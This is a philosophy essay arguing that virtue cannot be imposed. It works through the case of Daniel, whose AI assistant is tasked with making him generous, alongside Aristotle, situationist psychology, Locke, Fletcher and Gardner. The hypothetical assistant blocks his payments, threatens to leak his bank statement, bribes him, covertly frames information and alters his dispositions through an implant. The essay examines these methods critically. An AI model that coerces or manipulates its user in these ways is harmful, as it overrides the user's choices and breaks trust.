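# Why virtue cannot be imposed on others by an AI system

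## The claim and the kinds of influence an AI system has

Some moral philosophers hold that nobody can impose virtue on another person. By virtue they mean a stable, good state of character, such as generosity or honesty, that shows in choice, feeling and judgement. They grant that pressure can get someone to give money away or tell the truth, but deny that it can make the gift generous or the truth-telling honest. They follow Aristotle in holding that a person acts virtuously only if they choose the action for its own sake and from a settled character. Someone who lacks that motive and character is only conforming to what a virtuous person would do.

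The thesis now has a practical use because some AI researchers propose building systems that improve their users. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoiding harm, and it counts character and virtue as part of flourishing. Such a system might talk to its users every day and have access to their bank accounts. It would have many ways of getting them to behave well, and some would leave much more up to the user than others.

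### Daniel and his assistant

Daniel earns well and is stingy. An AI assistant manages his calendar, messages and accounts, and somebody has set it to make him generous. His friend Ruth has just lost her job and is £200 short on her rent. Daniel could easily afford to send her the money.

Daniel has a good reason to send Ruth the £200, because she is in trouble and he can help at little cost. Some of the ways the assistant could get him to send it depend on his grasp of that reason, and others do not. Imposition means bringing about conduct or character in a person through influence that does not depend on their own grasp of the reasons that make the action good. A quick check for imposition is to ask whether the same method would still get Daniel to send the money if Ruth's trouble meant nothing to him.

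The bluntest method is for the assistant to block every payment from Daniel's account except a transfer to Ruth. After a few days without groceries, Daniel makes the transfer, but he would have done so even if he hated her.

A threat leaves Daniel slightly more to think about. The assistant warns him that unless he pays by Friday, all his friends will receive a copy of his bank statement. El-Sayed, Brown, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, borrow the philosopher Allen Wood's account of coercion, on which the victim typically acts because he has "no acceptable alternative". They add that a system without a body can still coerce through text and images, for instance by blackmail. Daniel reasons perfectly well under the threat, but he weighs £200 against the embarrassment and doesn't consider Ruth's rent.

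A gentler method is for the assistant to pay him. It offers Daniel £250, from a budget provided by whoever set it up, if he sends Ruth £200. He loses no options and ends up £50 richer. He also acts for a reason, but it is an ulterior motive, meaning a reason other than the features that make the action good. The indifferent Daniel would take the deal too. Steven Wall's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) quotes a related complaint by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron about governments that reward worthwhile pursuits. Waldron wrote that deliberately changing a person's payoffs treats him as incapable of deciding "on the merits of the case".

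A preset monthly donation requires even less of Daniel. The assistant arranges for £50 a month to go to a local hardship fund and sends him a message explaining how to cancel. This is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing any option or changing incentives much. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) discusses the standard example, a pension plan in which an employer enrols its staff by default. Some of them stay in the plan only because they never look at the form. If Daniel never opens the message, the donation continues only because he hasn't noticed it, and it is an imposition. But he might open the message, think about the people the fund helps, and deliberately leave the donation running. In that case, the preset has only brought the matter to his attention. So the same setting can be an imposition on one user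 and not on another, and nobody could tell which from the payments alone.

The assistant could also influence Daniel covertly through how it presents information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90 per cent survival rate than when they hear of a 10 per cent fatality rate. The assistant could similarly describe £200 as less than Daniel spent on taxis last month, and deliver Ruth's message at the hour when, according to its records, he is easiest to persuade. Everything it tells him is true, but he does not know that it chose the wording and timing for their effect on him. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

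The check with the indifferent Daniel is too crude here, because framing usually needs some sympathy to work on. But the wording still changes his decision, since he would have said no to a plainer description of the same situation. Covert framing does not have to bypass his reasoning, either. On the philosopher Massimo Renzo's account, manipulation makes use of people's rational capacities and can lead them to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Daniel does this if he helps Ruth because the sum sounded trivial.

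Open argument is different. The assistant discloses that its purpose is to encourage generosity, lays out Ruth's position, and gives the case for helping her. El-Sayed and colleagues call this rational persuasion. On the indifferent Daniel it would fail unless it changed what he saw, so if he pays, he pays because he has come to see Ruth's trouble as a reason. Three things could spoil this:

- The reasons might be false, in which case Daniel deliberates on what only looks like a reason.
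- The disclosure might be selective. A system can reveal one of its purposes in order to hide another.
- The argument might be about the wrong thing. An assistant that set out, quite openly, how generous people get promoted faster would be supplying Daniel with an ulterior motive.

An appeal to feeling isn't necessarily manipulative. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation mentions appeals to the Golden Rule, in which one person asks another to imagine being treated the same way. These appeals often work more through feelings than facts, and it is hard to believe that all of them are manipulative. If Daniel pictures himself opening the landlord's letter and winces, he probably understands Ruth's position better than before.

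Asking questions can leave Daniel to do even more of the thinking himself. "What would you hope for from Ruth if you had lost your job?" contains no argument or instruction. Koralus holds that a question from anyone can lead a person to change their view by their own standards, and that the new view is then still their own. He explains that when people reason, they aim, if only weakly, at what he calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which a judgement would survive whichever of an appropriate range of questions they took up. If a question helps Daniel towards that state, the resulting view is his own. But not every question does this. Koralus imagines a food-delivery platform that asks a hurried customer, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" The customer feels a pang of missing out and orders something he would not have chosen on reflection. "Have you seen what your colleagues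 gave?" could likewise lead Daniel to a choice he would not have made on reflection.

Finally, the assistant could alter Daniel's dispositions directly. Suppose that it controls an implant and overnight strengthens his sympathy and loosens his attachment to money. Philosophers of free will discuss a more extreme case, global manipulation, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states by neural engineering, brainwashing or supernatural means, whereas Daniel's case concerns a single trait. He did not change because he grasped a reason, so the assistant has imposed the change on him, and it has imposed character rather than conduct. His behaviour the next morning is harder to classify, because he may see that Ruth needs help and give for that reason, but with a sensitivity that he did nothing to develop.

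### Force, permission and consent

Ranking influences by how much they depend on reasons gives a different order from ranking them by force. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, placed ways of getting people to act on a spectrum from compulsion through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. Enticement is milder than persuasion on that spectrum, but enticing Daniel with £250 imposes on him, while persuading him with honest arguments does not.

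The definition also doesn't settle what is permissible. An assistant that blocks a payment to a fraudster imposes something on Daniel but may well help him. On the other hand, El-Sayed and colleagues cite Akhlaghi's argument that even rational persuasion about life-changing choices, such as becoming a parent, may fail to respect people's right to learn who they will become by making the choice themselves.

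Laukkonen and colleagues use "imposition" in a different sense from the one defined above. They contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their actions into line with their own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals for them. Their distinction concerns where the goal comes from, whereas the definition above concerns how the influence reaches the person, so influence towards a goal the user chose can still be imposition. Daniel might have asked for an assistant that would make him generous, and it might then move him by covert framing, which does not depend on his seeing why Ruth needs help. Or he might have set up the monthly donation himself, because he knows that he overlooks people in her position. That donation does depend on his grasp of the reasons, which he exercised once, in advance.

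### The constitutive claim and the causal claim

"Virtue cannot be imposed" can mean two things. The constitutive claim is that an imposed action is by definition not virtuous. The causal claim is that outside influence cannot lead to virtue later. People easily confuse the two, but the first can be true while the second is false.

In January, the preset donation takes £50 from Daniel's account without his knowledge. In March, bored on a train, he reads a newsletter that the fund sends its donors. In June he goes to see the place. By December he knows several of the families who rely on it, has cancelled the preset donation, and gives more than before, making each donation himself. He has also started to notice when friends are short of money. Suppose he is now generous in the full sense, meaning that he gives gladly, because people need it, and would do so with nobody watching.

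January's payment was still not an act of generosity, because he did not choose it or even know about it. The constitutive claim is true of that payment, whatever happened afterwards. The causal claim is false in his case, because he would never have received the newsletter without the preset.

Whether real people change in this way is a separate question, but the idea has precedents. *EudAImonia*, an article on virtue ethics and artificial intelligence, restates the Aristotelian view that people acquire virtues of character only through repeated activity, and that a single virtuous act does not make a virtuous character. If so, someone who arranges for another person to repeat virtuous acts might help that person become virtuous. *About Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI systems will inevitably shape their users because they can nudge people towards repeated practices and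 habits. It suggests that designers might build these systems to help users form virtues, but adds that the same mechanism could encourage vices. Wall makes a similar allowance without discussing AI. He writes that nobody can compel another person to develop all of her capacities, but people can work to secure conditions in which she is likely to develop them herself.

The two claims also require different kinds of evidence. If generosity requires that the giver choose the gift, no experiment could show that January's payment was generous. The causal claim, if it allows no exceptions, is refuted by a single person who changes as Daniel did. Weaker versions are harder to refute. Payments or covert framing might seldom lead to virtue, or might make it less likely than leaving the person alone would, and only studies of actual people could settle that.

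### Three targets

Somebody gave Daniel's assistant the goal of making him generous. A designer could have given it a different goal, and the £200 might still have gone to Ruth.

A system with a perfectionist target aims to develop human excellence, including virtue, whether or not people desire or enjoy it. Perfectionists, on Wall's definition, hold that what is good is not good because anyone wants or enjoys it. An assistant with this target succeeds when Daniel becomes generous, even if he would rather have stayed as he was. Something close to a perfectionist standard already appears in AI evaluation. The rubric in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems' answers, gives a weight of 5 to whether an answer fits at least three quarters of the principles for a given dimension of flourishing, and a weight of 1 to whether it prompts further discussion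 or introspection.

A hedonic target is the aim of increasing pleasure and reducing suffering. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* explains that hedonists think friendship, a university degree or a lottery win is good for someone only because it increases pleasure or reduces pain. Some prefer the word "enjoyment" because "pleasure" suggests bodily indulgence. Nobody can measure pleasure directly, so researchers use stand-ins such as self-reports or the U-index, which tracks the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. An assistant with this target would judge Daniel's gift by the relief it brings Ruth and any pleasure or irritation it causes him.

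A welfarist target, in the narrow sense that contrasts with these two, is the aim of making people's lives go better by their own standards, which might be their satisfaction with their lives or their desires. Daniel's behaviour reveals a desire to keep his money, but many desire theorists care about what he would want if he were fully informed and had time to think. They may also give more weight to what he wants his life as a whole to be like than to what he wants this afternoon. If an informed Daniel would want to be the kind of friend who helps, a welfarist assistant has a reason to encourage generosity; otherwise, it has no reason to do so for his sake.

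These labels overlap in ordinary philosophical use. Hedonism is a theory of well-being, so in a wider sense a hedonist is a welfarist too. Objective-list theorists hold that well-being consists in certain goods, such as knowledge and deep relationships, however one feels about them. Some philosophers count excellence or virtue among those goods, so for them making Daniel generous is one way of making his life go better for him. Wall distinguishes excellence from well-being, because an excellent life may require a person to sacrifice some of his own well-being for other people. A designer who asks only for an assistant that "improves users' well-being" has therefore not chosen among the three targets, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* recommends that developers make clear which conception of well-being informs their design.

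## What Aristotle requires for an action to be virtuous

The constitutive claim goes back to a puzzle about learning in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, his main work on character. Aristotle says that people become just by doing just things. He then raises the objection that someone who does just things must already be just, just as someone who writes grammatically must already know grammar. His answer takes up most of Book II, chapter 4.

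Aristotle first denies that writing a correct sentence makes someone a grammarian. A person can write one by luck or because someone else told them what to write, and they become a grammarian only when the correctness comes from their own knowledge. If Daniel's assistant fixes every verb in his email to a landlord in Lyon, the email is in good French, but Daniel still doesn't know the grammar.

Aristotle requires more of a virtuous action than of a craft. The merit of a craft lies in its product, so Daniel's email to his landlord would be no better if he had conjugated the verbs himself. But whether Daniel acts generously when he sends money depends partly on his own condition. He must know what he is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm and stable character. Of these conditions, only knowledge matters for a craft. Aristotle therefore holds that someone who merely conforms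 does what a generous person would do, but does not do it generously.

### Force and ignorance

The knowledge condition is part of a wider requirement that the action be voluntary. In Book III, Aristotle counts an action as voluntary if it starts with the person and they know the particular circumstances. Force or ignorance can keep an action from being voluntary.

Aristotle defines force narrowly. The cause has to lie outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a whirlwind carries someone away. A sailor who throws his cargo overboard in a storm is not forced in this sense, because he decides to do it and moves his own limbs. Since nobody would dump cargo for its own sake, Aristotle calls such actions mixed, but he says they are closer to voluntary than involuntary.

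By this standard, most of the assistant's pressure leaves Daniel's payment voluntary. If he pays because the assistant has threatened to send his bank statement to his friends, he is like the sailor. The offer of £250 doesn't force him either. Aristotle denies that pleasant things compel people. People always act for something pleasant or noble, so if such things compelled them, every action would be compulsory. The payment would be forced in the strict sense only if the assistant transferred the money itself or moved Daniel's thumb. Daniel still chooses to pay when he is threatened, so the problem is usually his reason for choosing.

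A passage in Book V complicates this. A man returns a deposit unwillingly because he fears the consequences, and Aristotle says that he acts justly only "accidentally". Aristotle treats the act as involuntary, which is hard to reconcile with what he says about the sailor. But whether or not the act is voluntary, the man doesn't act justly, even though he does what a just person would do.

Ignorance makes an action involuntary when it concerns particulars, such as whom the action affects or what will result from it. One of Aristotle's examples is a person who kills someone with a drug meant to save him. Daniel's January donation wasn't voluntary either, because he didn't notice it. Aristotle adds that someone who is sorry on finding out acted involuntarily, whereas someone who doesn't mind acted "not-voluntarily". If Daniel finds the January payment on his statement and doesn't mind, he still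 didn't make it voluntarily, so it isn't a gift.

Aristotle does not excuse people for being ignorant of what is worth caring about. If Daniel knows that Ruth is £200 short but can't see why that should concern him, Aristotle would call this ignorance a vice.

### Choice

Aristotle defines choice (*prohairesis*) as a desire, reached by deliberation, for something in one's own power. He thinks it reveals character more reliably than actions do. In his view, children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and the same is true of an adult who acts on the spur of the moment.

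Deliberation starts from an end that the person already has. A doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to, and works backwards until he comes to something he can do now, as a geometer takes apart a finished figure to find out how to draw it. Suppose Daniel wants Ruth to keep her flat. She needs another £200 to pay the rent by Friday. She might refuse a gift from him but accept a loan with no repayment date. He could transfer the money tonight, so he opens his banking app. He chooses this step, which comes last in his reasoning and first in his action.

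Other people can take part in this. Aristotle says we consult advisers on important matters because we distrust our own judgement, and that what our friends can do is in a way something we can do ourselves. Daniel's choice is just as much his own if the assistant told him when the rent was due or set up the transfer.

If Daniel chooses the transfer as a means of keeping Ruth housed, it is hard to see how he also chooses it for its own sake, as the second condition requires. The best answer is probably that sending her the money is, in these circumstances, how he helps her, so helping her is not a separate benefit he gets from the transfer, as a promotion would be. This fits Aristotle's account in Book IV of generosity with money, which his translators call liberality. The generous person gives because it is noble to give, and gives the right amount to the right people at the right time. Someone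 who gives for any other reason "must be called by some other name".

Daniel's gift is noble because Ruth needs the money and he can spare it. He can therefore give for the sake of the noble without thinking about his own nobility, even though the word "noble" can make it sound as if the giver is admiring himself.

### Character and practical wisdom

The third condition takes the longest to meet. In W. D. Ross's translation of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, the action must proceed from "a firm and unchangeable character". Aristotle calls a settled state of this kind a *hexis*, and he concludes by elimination that virtue is one. Virtue can't be a feeling, because nobody earns praise simply for being angry or afraid. It can't be a capacity for feeling either, because people have those by nature, and nobody is good merely for being able to feel pity. That leaves a *hexis*, which is the way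 a person is disposed towards such feelings, well or badly.

In Book II, chapter 6, Aristotle fully defines virtue as a state of character concerned with choice, lying in a mean relative to us, which reason determines as a person of practical wisdom would determine it. The mean depends on the person. If ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two are too little, a trainer shouldn't automatically order six, which would be too little for Milo the wrestler and too much for a beginner. With money, the mean lies between stinginess and wastefulness, and it depends on what the giver has, so a poorer person can be more generous with a smaller gift. A system that maximised Daniel's donations would therefore push him past generosity towards wastefulness.

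Aristotle treats the pleasure or pain a person feels in acting as a sign of their character. A person who abstains from a bodily pleasure is temperate if they are glad to do so, but not if they resent it. Similarly, a generous person enjoys giving, or at least doesn't find it painful, because someone who finds it painful would rather have kept the money. The pleasure is evidence of character but need not be the motive, so Daniel can enjoy helping Ruth without having done it for the enjoyment.

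Nobody can meet this condition immediately by deciding to. Aristotle says in Book V that handing over money is easy, but doing it as the result of a certain character is not. Such a character forms through repeated action, with help from laws and upbringing. He calls stinginess incurable, partly because old age seems to bring it on, and thinks wasteful people are much more likely to improve.

Aristotle also says in the grammar chapter that knowledge counts for little or nothing in having a virtue, which seems to conflict with his claim in Book VI that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom (*phronesis*). He seems to mean different kinds of knowledge. In the grammar chapter, he criticizes people who take refuge in theory, like patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then ignore the instructions. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for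 and why. A person who has it also acts on it. It takes experience, which is why a teenager can be good at geometry but not practically wise.

Some people are kind or brave from birth. Aristotle calls this natural virtue and finds it in children and animals too, but he compares it to a powerful body without sight, which falls heavily when it moves. If Daniel is naturally soft-hearted, he might send £200 to anyone with a sad story, including a fraudster. To be fully generous, he would also need practical wisdom. Cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever one aims at, would not be enough, because the fraudster has that too.

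Aristotle then considers whether a person could rely on somebody else's wisdom. People who want to be healthy follow a doctor's advice rather than study medicine, so people who want to do right might likewise follow the advice of someone wise. An assistant that always knew whom Daniel should help, and with how much, would be such an adviser.

His reply starts from people who do just things without being just, because they obey the law unwillingly, without knowing it, or for some external motive. A good person does these things by choice and for their own sake. But a choice is right only if the person has a good end, which comes from virtue of character, and the practical wisdom to work out how to achieve it. If Daniel follows good advice blindly, Ruth gets her money, but he hasn't seen for himself why this was the right way to help her. He can still take advice, as long as he can judge it.

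### Three ways of sending £200

Suppose that at 7.40 on Thursday evening Daniel sends Ruth £200.

A man might give someone money because an AI assistant has promised him £250 for doing so. He knows what he is doing and has worked out that he will profit, so he acts voluntarily and by choice. But he is merely conforming, because he hasn't chosen the gift for its own sake and would have sent the money to a stranger on the same terms.

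Or perhaps nobody is paying him. He reads Ruth's message, sees that she needs help, and thinks he ought to give it. Then he looks at his balance and hesitates. He types 150, changes it to 200, sends it, and is annoyed until bedtime. In Book VII, Aristotle calls this sort of person continent, or self-controlled: he has strong bad desires but acts against them because he judges that he should. An incontinent person has similar desires and gives in. Strictly, Aristotle reserves these words for bodily pleasures such as food and sex and applies them to money only by analogy, but the conflict between desire and judgment is similar.

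A generous Daniel reads the same message, wonders whether Ruth would rather call it a loan, sends the £200 and goes back to making dinner. He is glad he could help, and he has no contrary desire to overcome.

The self-controlled Daniel comes close to virtue. He acts by choice, as Aristotle says continent people do, and he does it for Ruth's sake. He might even be as reliable as the generous Daniel. But his annoyance shows that he lacks a character in which his desires agree with his judgement.

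Many people would admire Daniel more because the gift was harder for him to give. Aristotle gives them some support when he says that virtue is always concerned with what is harder, and that success is better when the task is hard. But a gift can be hard to give for different reasons. If Daniel were nearly broke, his circumstances would make it hard, and giving gladly would show unusual generosity. In fact he earns well, and the gift is hard only because he is too fond of money.

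The self-controlled Daniel acted on his own understanding of Ruth's need, so nobody imposed anything on him. An action can therefore fall short of virtue even when nobody has imposed it, and an AI assistant could stop imposing on its users without making any of them virtuous.

The three men's payments look the same, so an observer could tell the men apart only by watching them on other occasions, such as when the assistant offered no reward or after Daniel had an expensive month.

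### The situationist objection

Psychologists have spent decades studying how people's behaviour changes with the situation, and some philosophers think the results leave little room for Aristotle's third condition. The best known of these critics, Gilbert Harman and John Doris, are called situationists because they hold that differences in behaviour owe more to the situation than to character. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) challenges the phrase "firm and unchangeable" and opens with an experiment that Isen and Levin published in 1972. They left a dime in the coin return of a shopping-centre phone booth for some callers. As each caller left, an accomplice dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who did not find one.

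The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes a more serious test, run by Latané and Rodin in 1969. Participants heard a crash and a scream from the next room, followed by a woman's cries of pain, as if a bookcase had fallen on her. They helped 70 per cent of the time when alone, but only 7 per cent of the time when sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

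Most of the callers who found a dime behaved well, and so did most of the people who were alone. The critics are bothered that something so trivial made the difference, since a compassionate person shouldn't need a dime. Doris concludes that people mostly have "local" traits, such as being helpful just after finding a coin, rather than compassion that shows in all sorts of situations. *The Indispensability of Character* (2001), a reply to Harman, quotes his blunter claim that a person of seemingly ideal character does "pretty much what anyone else will do in exactly that situation". Neither experiment could prove that nobody is virtuous, and Doris accepts that a few people may be.

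The phone-booth study is weak evidence for this. It involved only 41 people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes problems with replicating it, although many other studies of mood and helping have found a similar pattern. It also observed each caller only once, so it cannot show how a person behaves across situations.

The emergency took place in a laboratory, and people may behave differently on the street. Philpot and colleagues examined 219 CCTV recordings of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them. But on average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so the finding doesn't show that most people are brave or compassionate.

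Harman also argues that ordinary judgements of character rest on the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of attributing to character what the situation explains. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, finds good reasons to doubt that the effects seen in experiments pervade everyday judgements of other people. That weakens Harman's case against believing in character, but it doesn't explain why so few people went to help the woman.

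Some defenders of character suggest that the participants were compassionate but that another virtue, such as trust in the stranger who stayed put, outweighed their compassion. It is hard to think of a virtue that would stop 24 people from picking up some papers. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver gave a more convincing explanation of cases like the emergency. They argued that people are afraid of embarrassing themselves and don't realise how strongly this affects them. This explanation does appeal to a disposition, but a disposition to leave a woman under a bookcase for fear of embarrassment is hardly a virtue.

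Aristotle's defenders most often reply that he never thought virtue was common, and the text supports them. Aristotle places most people somewhere between self-control and the lack of it, leaning if anything towards the lack of it. He also holds that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues of character, so Daniel could not be generous in the full sense and still be a coward. Few people would meet that standard. Michael DePaul similarly argues that Plato would have predicted the results Harman cites.

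Another reply is that virtue is a reliable way of seeing what matters, and the experiments show only how hard it is to act on what one sees. Doris answers this reply with an epitaph: "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely". Aristotle could hardly accept that reply either, since he denies that knowing what to do is enough for practical wisdom.

The rarity reply seems right as a defence of Aristotle. If virtue is very rare, the constitutive claim is still true, because it concerns what would count as a virtuous action and not how many people perform one, but it matters much less in practice. The complaint against imposing generosity on Daniel was that he would act generously without being generous. If he was never going to be generous, that complaint loses most of its force, and Ruth still gets her rent. A designer who believed the situationists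 might conclude that the best way to improve people is to keep arranging circumstances that prompt good conduct, such as finding a dime in a phone booth.

The argument could also do without the third condition, a stable character. Someone who lacks one can still help a friend one afternoon because the friend needs it, which is different from helping for £250. Imposition would still spoil that choice, because it secures the help in a way that does not depend on the friend's need. The thesis would then be more modest, covering only single choices, but it would apply to everyone, including people who will never be virtuous. The dime is still a problem for this thesis. A caller who finds it may pick up the papers because they are blowing away, yet would have walked past them in a slightly worse mood. It isn't obvious whether finding the coin helped him see a reason to help or took the place of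 one.

Mark Alfano agrees that most people lack robust traits, but argues that we have reason to call them generous anyway, because adults become more generous when others tell them they are. An assistant might improve Daniel by praising a generosity he doesn't yet have, even if he never considered Ruth's position. Aristotle could accept this as a cause of virtue, provided that Daniel eventually gave for Ruth's sake and from a character of his own. Alfano's view is more radical, because he thinks there is no virtue without social reinforcement.

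## The argument that virtue cannot be imposed, premise by premise

Aristotle's account of virtuous action does not by itself show that nobody can bring about such an action in someone else. That takes a further argument, which has five steps:

1. People act virtuously only when they choose the action for its own sake.
2. Someone who acts because of an imposition acts for the reason that the influence supplies, or for no reason of their own.
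3. The reason that the influence supplies is an ulterior motive.
4. So someone who acts because of an imposition does not act virtuously.
5. So nobody can impose virtue on another person.

When Daniel sends Ruth £200 to collect the assistant's £250, his reason for acting comes from the influence. The preset donation fails in the other way step 2 allows, because in January he had no reason for giving. The argument uses only one of Aristotle's three conditions, because an action that fails any one of them is not virtuous.

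### Milton, Locke and Fletcher

Philosophers and pamphleteers first used arguments like this against governments. The poet John Milton's version, *The Areopagitica* (November 1644), protests against Parliament's order of June 1643 regulating the printing of books (Jebb, 1918, *Milton and Freedom of Speech*). Milton answers people who complain that God allowed Adam to sin. He argues that God gave Adam reason, and therefore freedom to choose, "for reason is but choosing", and that Adam would have been a puppet without that freedom. He adds that nobody values obedience, love or a gift that comes from force, and that Adam's merit lay in resisting a temptation that God kept almost always in front of him.

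Milton mainly attacks the removal of temptation, which the five steps handle awkwardly. If the assistant blocks a betting site, Daniel doesn't bet, but he hasn't acted for a bad reason, because he hasn't done anything. Milton would give him no credit for it. But the merit Milton describes, resisting something attractive, sounds more like what Aristotle calls self-control than what Aristotle calls virtue. A fully temperate Daniel wouldn't be much tempted by the site, and it would be odd to think less of him for that.

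John Locke made the best-known argument of this kind in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), which opposes the use of force to bring people to the true religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke’s Political Philosophy* finds three philosophical reasons in it:

- Neither God nor the people's consent has put rulers in charge of anyone's soul.
- True religion consists in genuine inward persuasion, which force cannot produce.
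- The world's rulers disagree about religion, so making everyone follow their own ruler would not lead more people to the true one.

Locke's point about inward persuasion is the one that resembles the argument about virtue. It concerns only force, and Locke allows a ruler to argue with people, as anyone else may. *Locke and the politics and theology of toleration* criticizes recent commentators for treating a supporting claim, such as the uselessness of persecution, as central to his theory. If that criticism is right, his case for toleration could survive even if the point about inward persuasion failed.

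Daniel can send £200 whenever he likes, but he can't believe something just because somebody pays him to. In this respect, his motives are more like his beliefs than his payments. Suppose the assistant offered him £250 for a gift made purely out of concern for Ruth. He might badly want the money and still be unable to make himself feel that concern by this evening. Locke's point therefore applies to virtue too, as long as virtue depends on motive.

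The law professor George Fletcher (2006) also extends the argument from belief to moral conduct. In *Political Theory and Criminal Law*, he calls the attempt to coerce people into moral action "self-contradictory" because the threat of punishment becomes one of their motives, which limits their ability to act solely on a reasoned judgement of what duty requires. He reduces this to three propositions: morality requires autonomy, law requires coercion, and coercion compromises autonomy. He concludes that the state cannot punish people in order to make them behave morally. He takes this view of moral action from Kant, who he thinks was repeating Locke's theory of toleration.

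Fletcher changes the argument by bringing in autonomy. In the five steps, the £250 is a problem because it is the wrong kind of reason for a gift, whereas Fletcher would object that somebody else supplied that reason.

### Gardner on the wrong kind of reason

The legal philosopher John Gardner thought that people who accept Fletcher's view treat these two complaints as one. In *Prohibiting Immoralities* (2007, *Cardozo Law Review*, vol. 28), he agrees that the wrong kind of reason spoils a virtuous action but denies that it matters where that reason came from.

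He begins by separating two meanings of autonomy. Personal autonomy means being the author of one's own life, which requires a decent range of worthwhile options and the freedom to choose among them over time. Moral autonomy means being the author of the principles one acts on. A prisoner has very little personal autonomy, but he can still work out for himself whether it is wrong to pull the wings off a fly for fun. Slaves and prisoners have often behaved admirably, so Fletcher can't plausibly mean that morality requires personal autonomy. He must mean that an action has moral value only if the person is the author of the principle behind it.

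Gardner suspects that this claim gets its appeal from a better one, which he calls the Aristotelian thesis. It holds that nobody can exhibit a particular virtue while acting from an ulterior motive, meaning a reason beyond the features that make the action typical of that virtue. An honest person tells the truth because it is the truth. If Daniel tells it to please his friends, to enjoy having behaved well, or to become an honest person, he isn't exhibiting honesty. This fits Aristotle's view of learning, in which someone who gives money away as practice in generosity is not yet giving generously.

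Promises are Gardner's best example. Suppose Daniel once promised Ruth he would help if she ever lost her job, and he now sends the £200 because he promised. That is a respectable moral motive, and it shows that he is trustworthy. It doesn't show that he is generous, because he would have paid just as promptly if he had promised the money to someone rich. Nobody else gave him this motive, since the promise was his own idea, so an ulterior motive can come entirely from the person who acts on it.

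Kant could avoid this result, Gardner says, by holding that there is really only one moral virtue. All virtuous people would then respond to the same feature of their actions, and no moral reason could be ulterior. Gardner thinks this is too much to accept, which seems right, since people who keep their promises exactly can be quite ungenerous.

The thesis also applies to prudence, which Aristotelians count among the virtues. Gardner imagines the police threatening to punish him for parking beside a fire hydrant. He shows prudence if he parks elsewhere to avoid the punishment, but not if he does so only because he promised someone he would stay out of trouble. The threat can't make him prudent, because it can only appeal to whatever prudence he already has. People miss this because threats are usually severe enough to move even the reckless. So an assistant that fined Daniel for overspending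 might protect his savings, but his response would draw only on the prudence he already had.

Gardner also considers the worry that obeying any authority means giving up moral autonomy. Robert Paul Wolff defended anarchism on this ground, arguing that an authority replaces a person's own reasons with its instructions. Joseph Raz answered that people can judge for themselves that an authority deserves their obedience. If Raz is right, Gardner says, moral autonomy may amount to no more than the ability and readiness to respond to reasons. People exercise that ability just as much when someone else gives them the reason. Morality requires autonomy in this thin sense, but almost everybody who acts for a reason has it.

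Where a reason came from may still matter in other ways. If the assistant threatens Daniel, he has a complaint against whoever set it up. He would have no such complaint if he paid Ruth's rent only because her landlord happened to be his boss and he wanted a promotion. But the complaint is about how other people have treated him, and his gift is no more generous in one case than in the other.

People can also show some virtue while being coerced. Gardner borrows a story in which gangsters threaten to torture a man and his family unless he opens his safe. He secretly takes a pill that makes him irrational, and their threats stop working. Until the pill took effect, he could still respond to reasons, and he could do so with more or less courage. Daniel might pay Ruth only because the assistant threatened him, but keep the threat from her because it would upset her. Paying her isn't generous,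 but sparing her feelings is kind, and nobody forced him to do that.

### Mixed motives, idle threats and real reasons

Suppose Daniel is selling his old car. The gearbox slips, and a buyer asks whether anything is wrong with the car. The assistant has just warned him that if he lies, it will post a public review calling him a cheat. He tells the buyer about the gearbox.

Daniel may have given his answer partly because it was true and partly because he was afraid of the review. Gardner thinks that a person with such mixed motives can show honesty and prudence at the same time. Some followers of Kant would say that the fear destroys the moral value of Daniel's answer, while others would say that it only reduces it. Gardner accepts that the answer is less admirable than one given without fear of punishment, but explains this differently. Life is easier for people who let the fear of punishment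 count for something, and we admire people less for doing what is easier, but their actions are no less virtuous. We may also admire a man who would hang rather than tell a lie and still think him too honest.

This seems right for some mixtures but too generous for others. If Daniel's concern for the truth would have been enough without the threat, the fear needn't count against his honesty. If he needed both the concern and the fear, he has some honesty, but less than an honest person has. Either way, step 2 is too simple, because it assumes that a person under an influence acts on only one reason. For mixed motives, the argument shows only that an action isn't virtuous to the extent that the ulterior motive explains it. It doesn't show that adding a threat or a payment weakens an existing good motive, which would have to be tested by experiments on incentives.

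Or perhaps Daniel read the warning, felt insulted, and told the buyer about the gearbox only because she had asked. Gardner holds that a threat coerces someone only if it figures in their reasoning. In this case the warning didn't figure in Daniel's, so nobody coerced him, and he spoke honestly. Most people obey most of the criminal law in the same way, without being moved by the threat of punishment. *How to Explain Things with Force (2016)* discusses a similar claim by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. He argues that when people do what the law requires for moral reasons, which he takes to exist independently of the law, the law hasn't affected their behaviour, and that this happens often.

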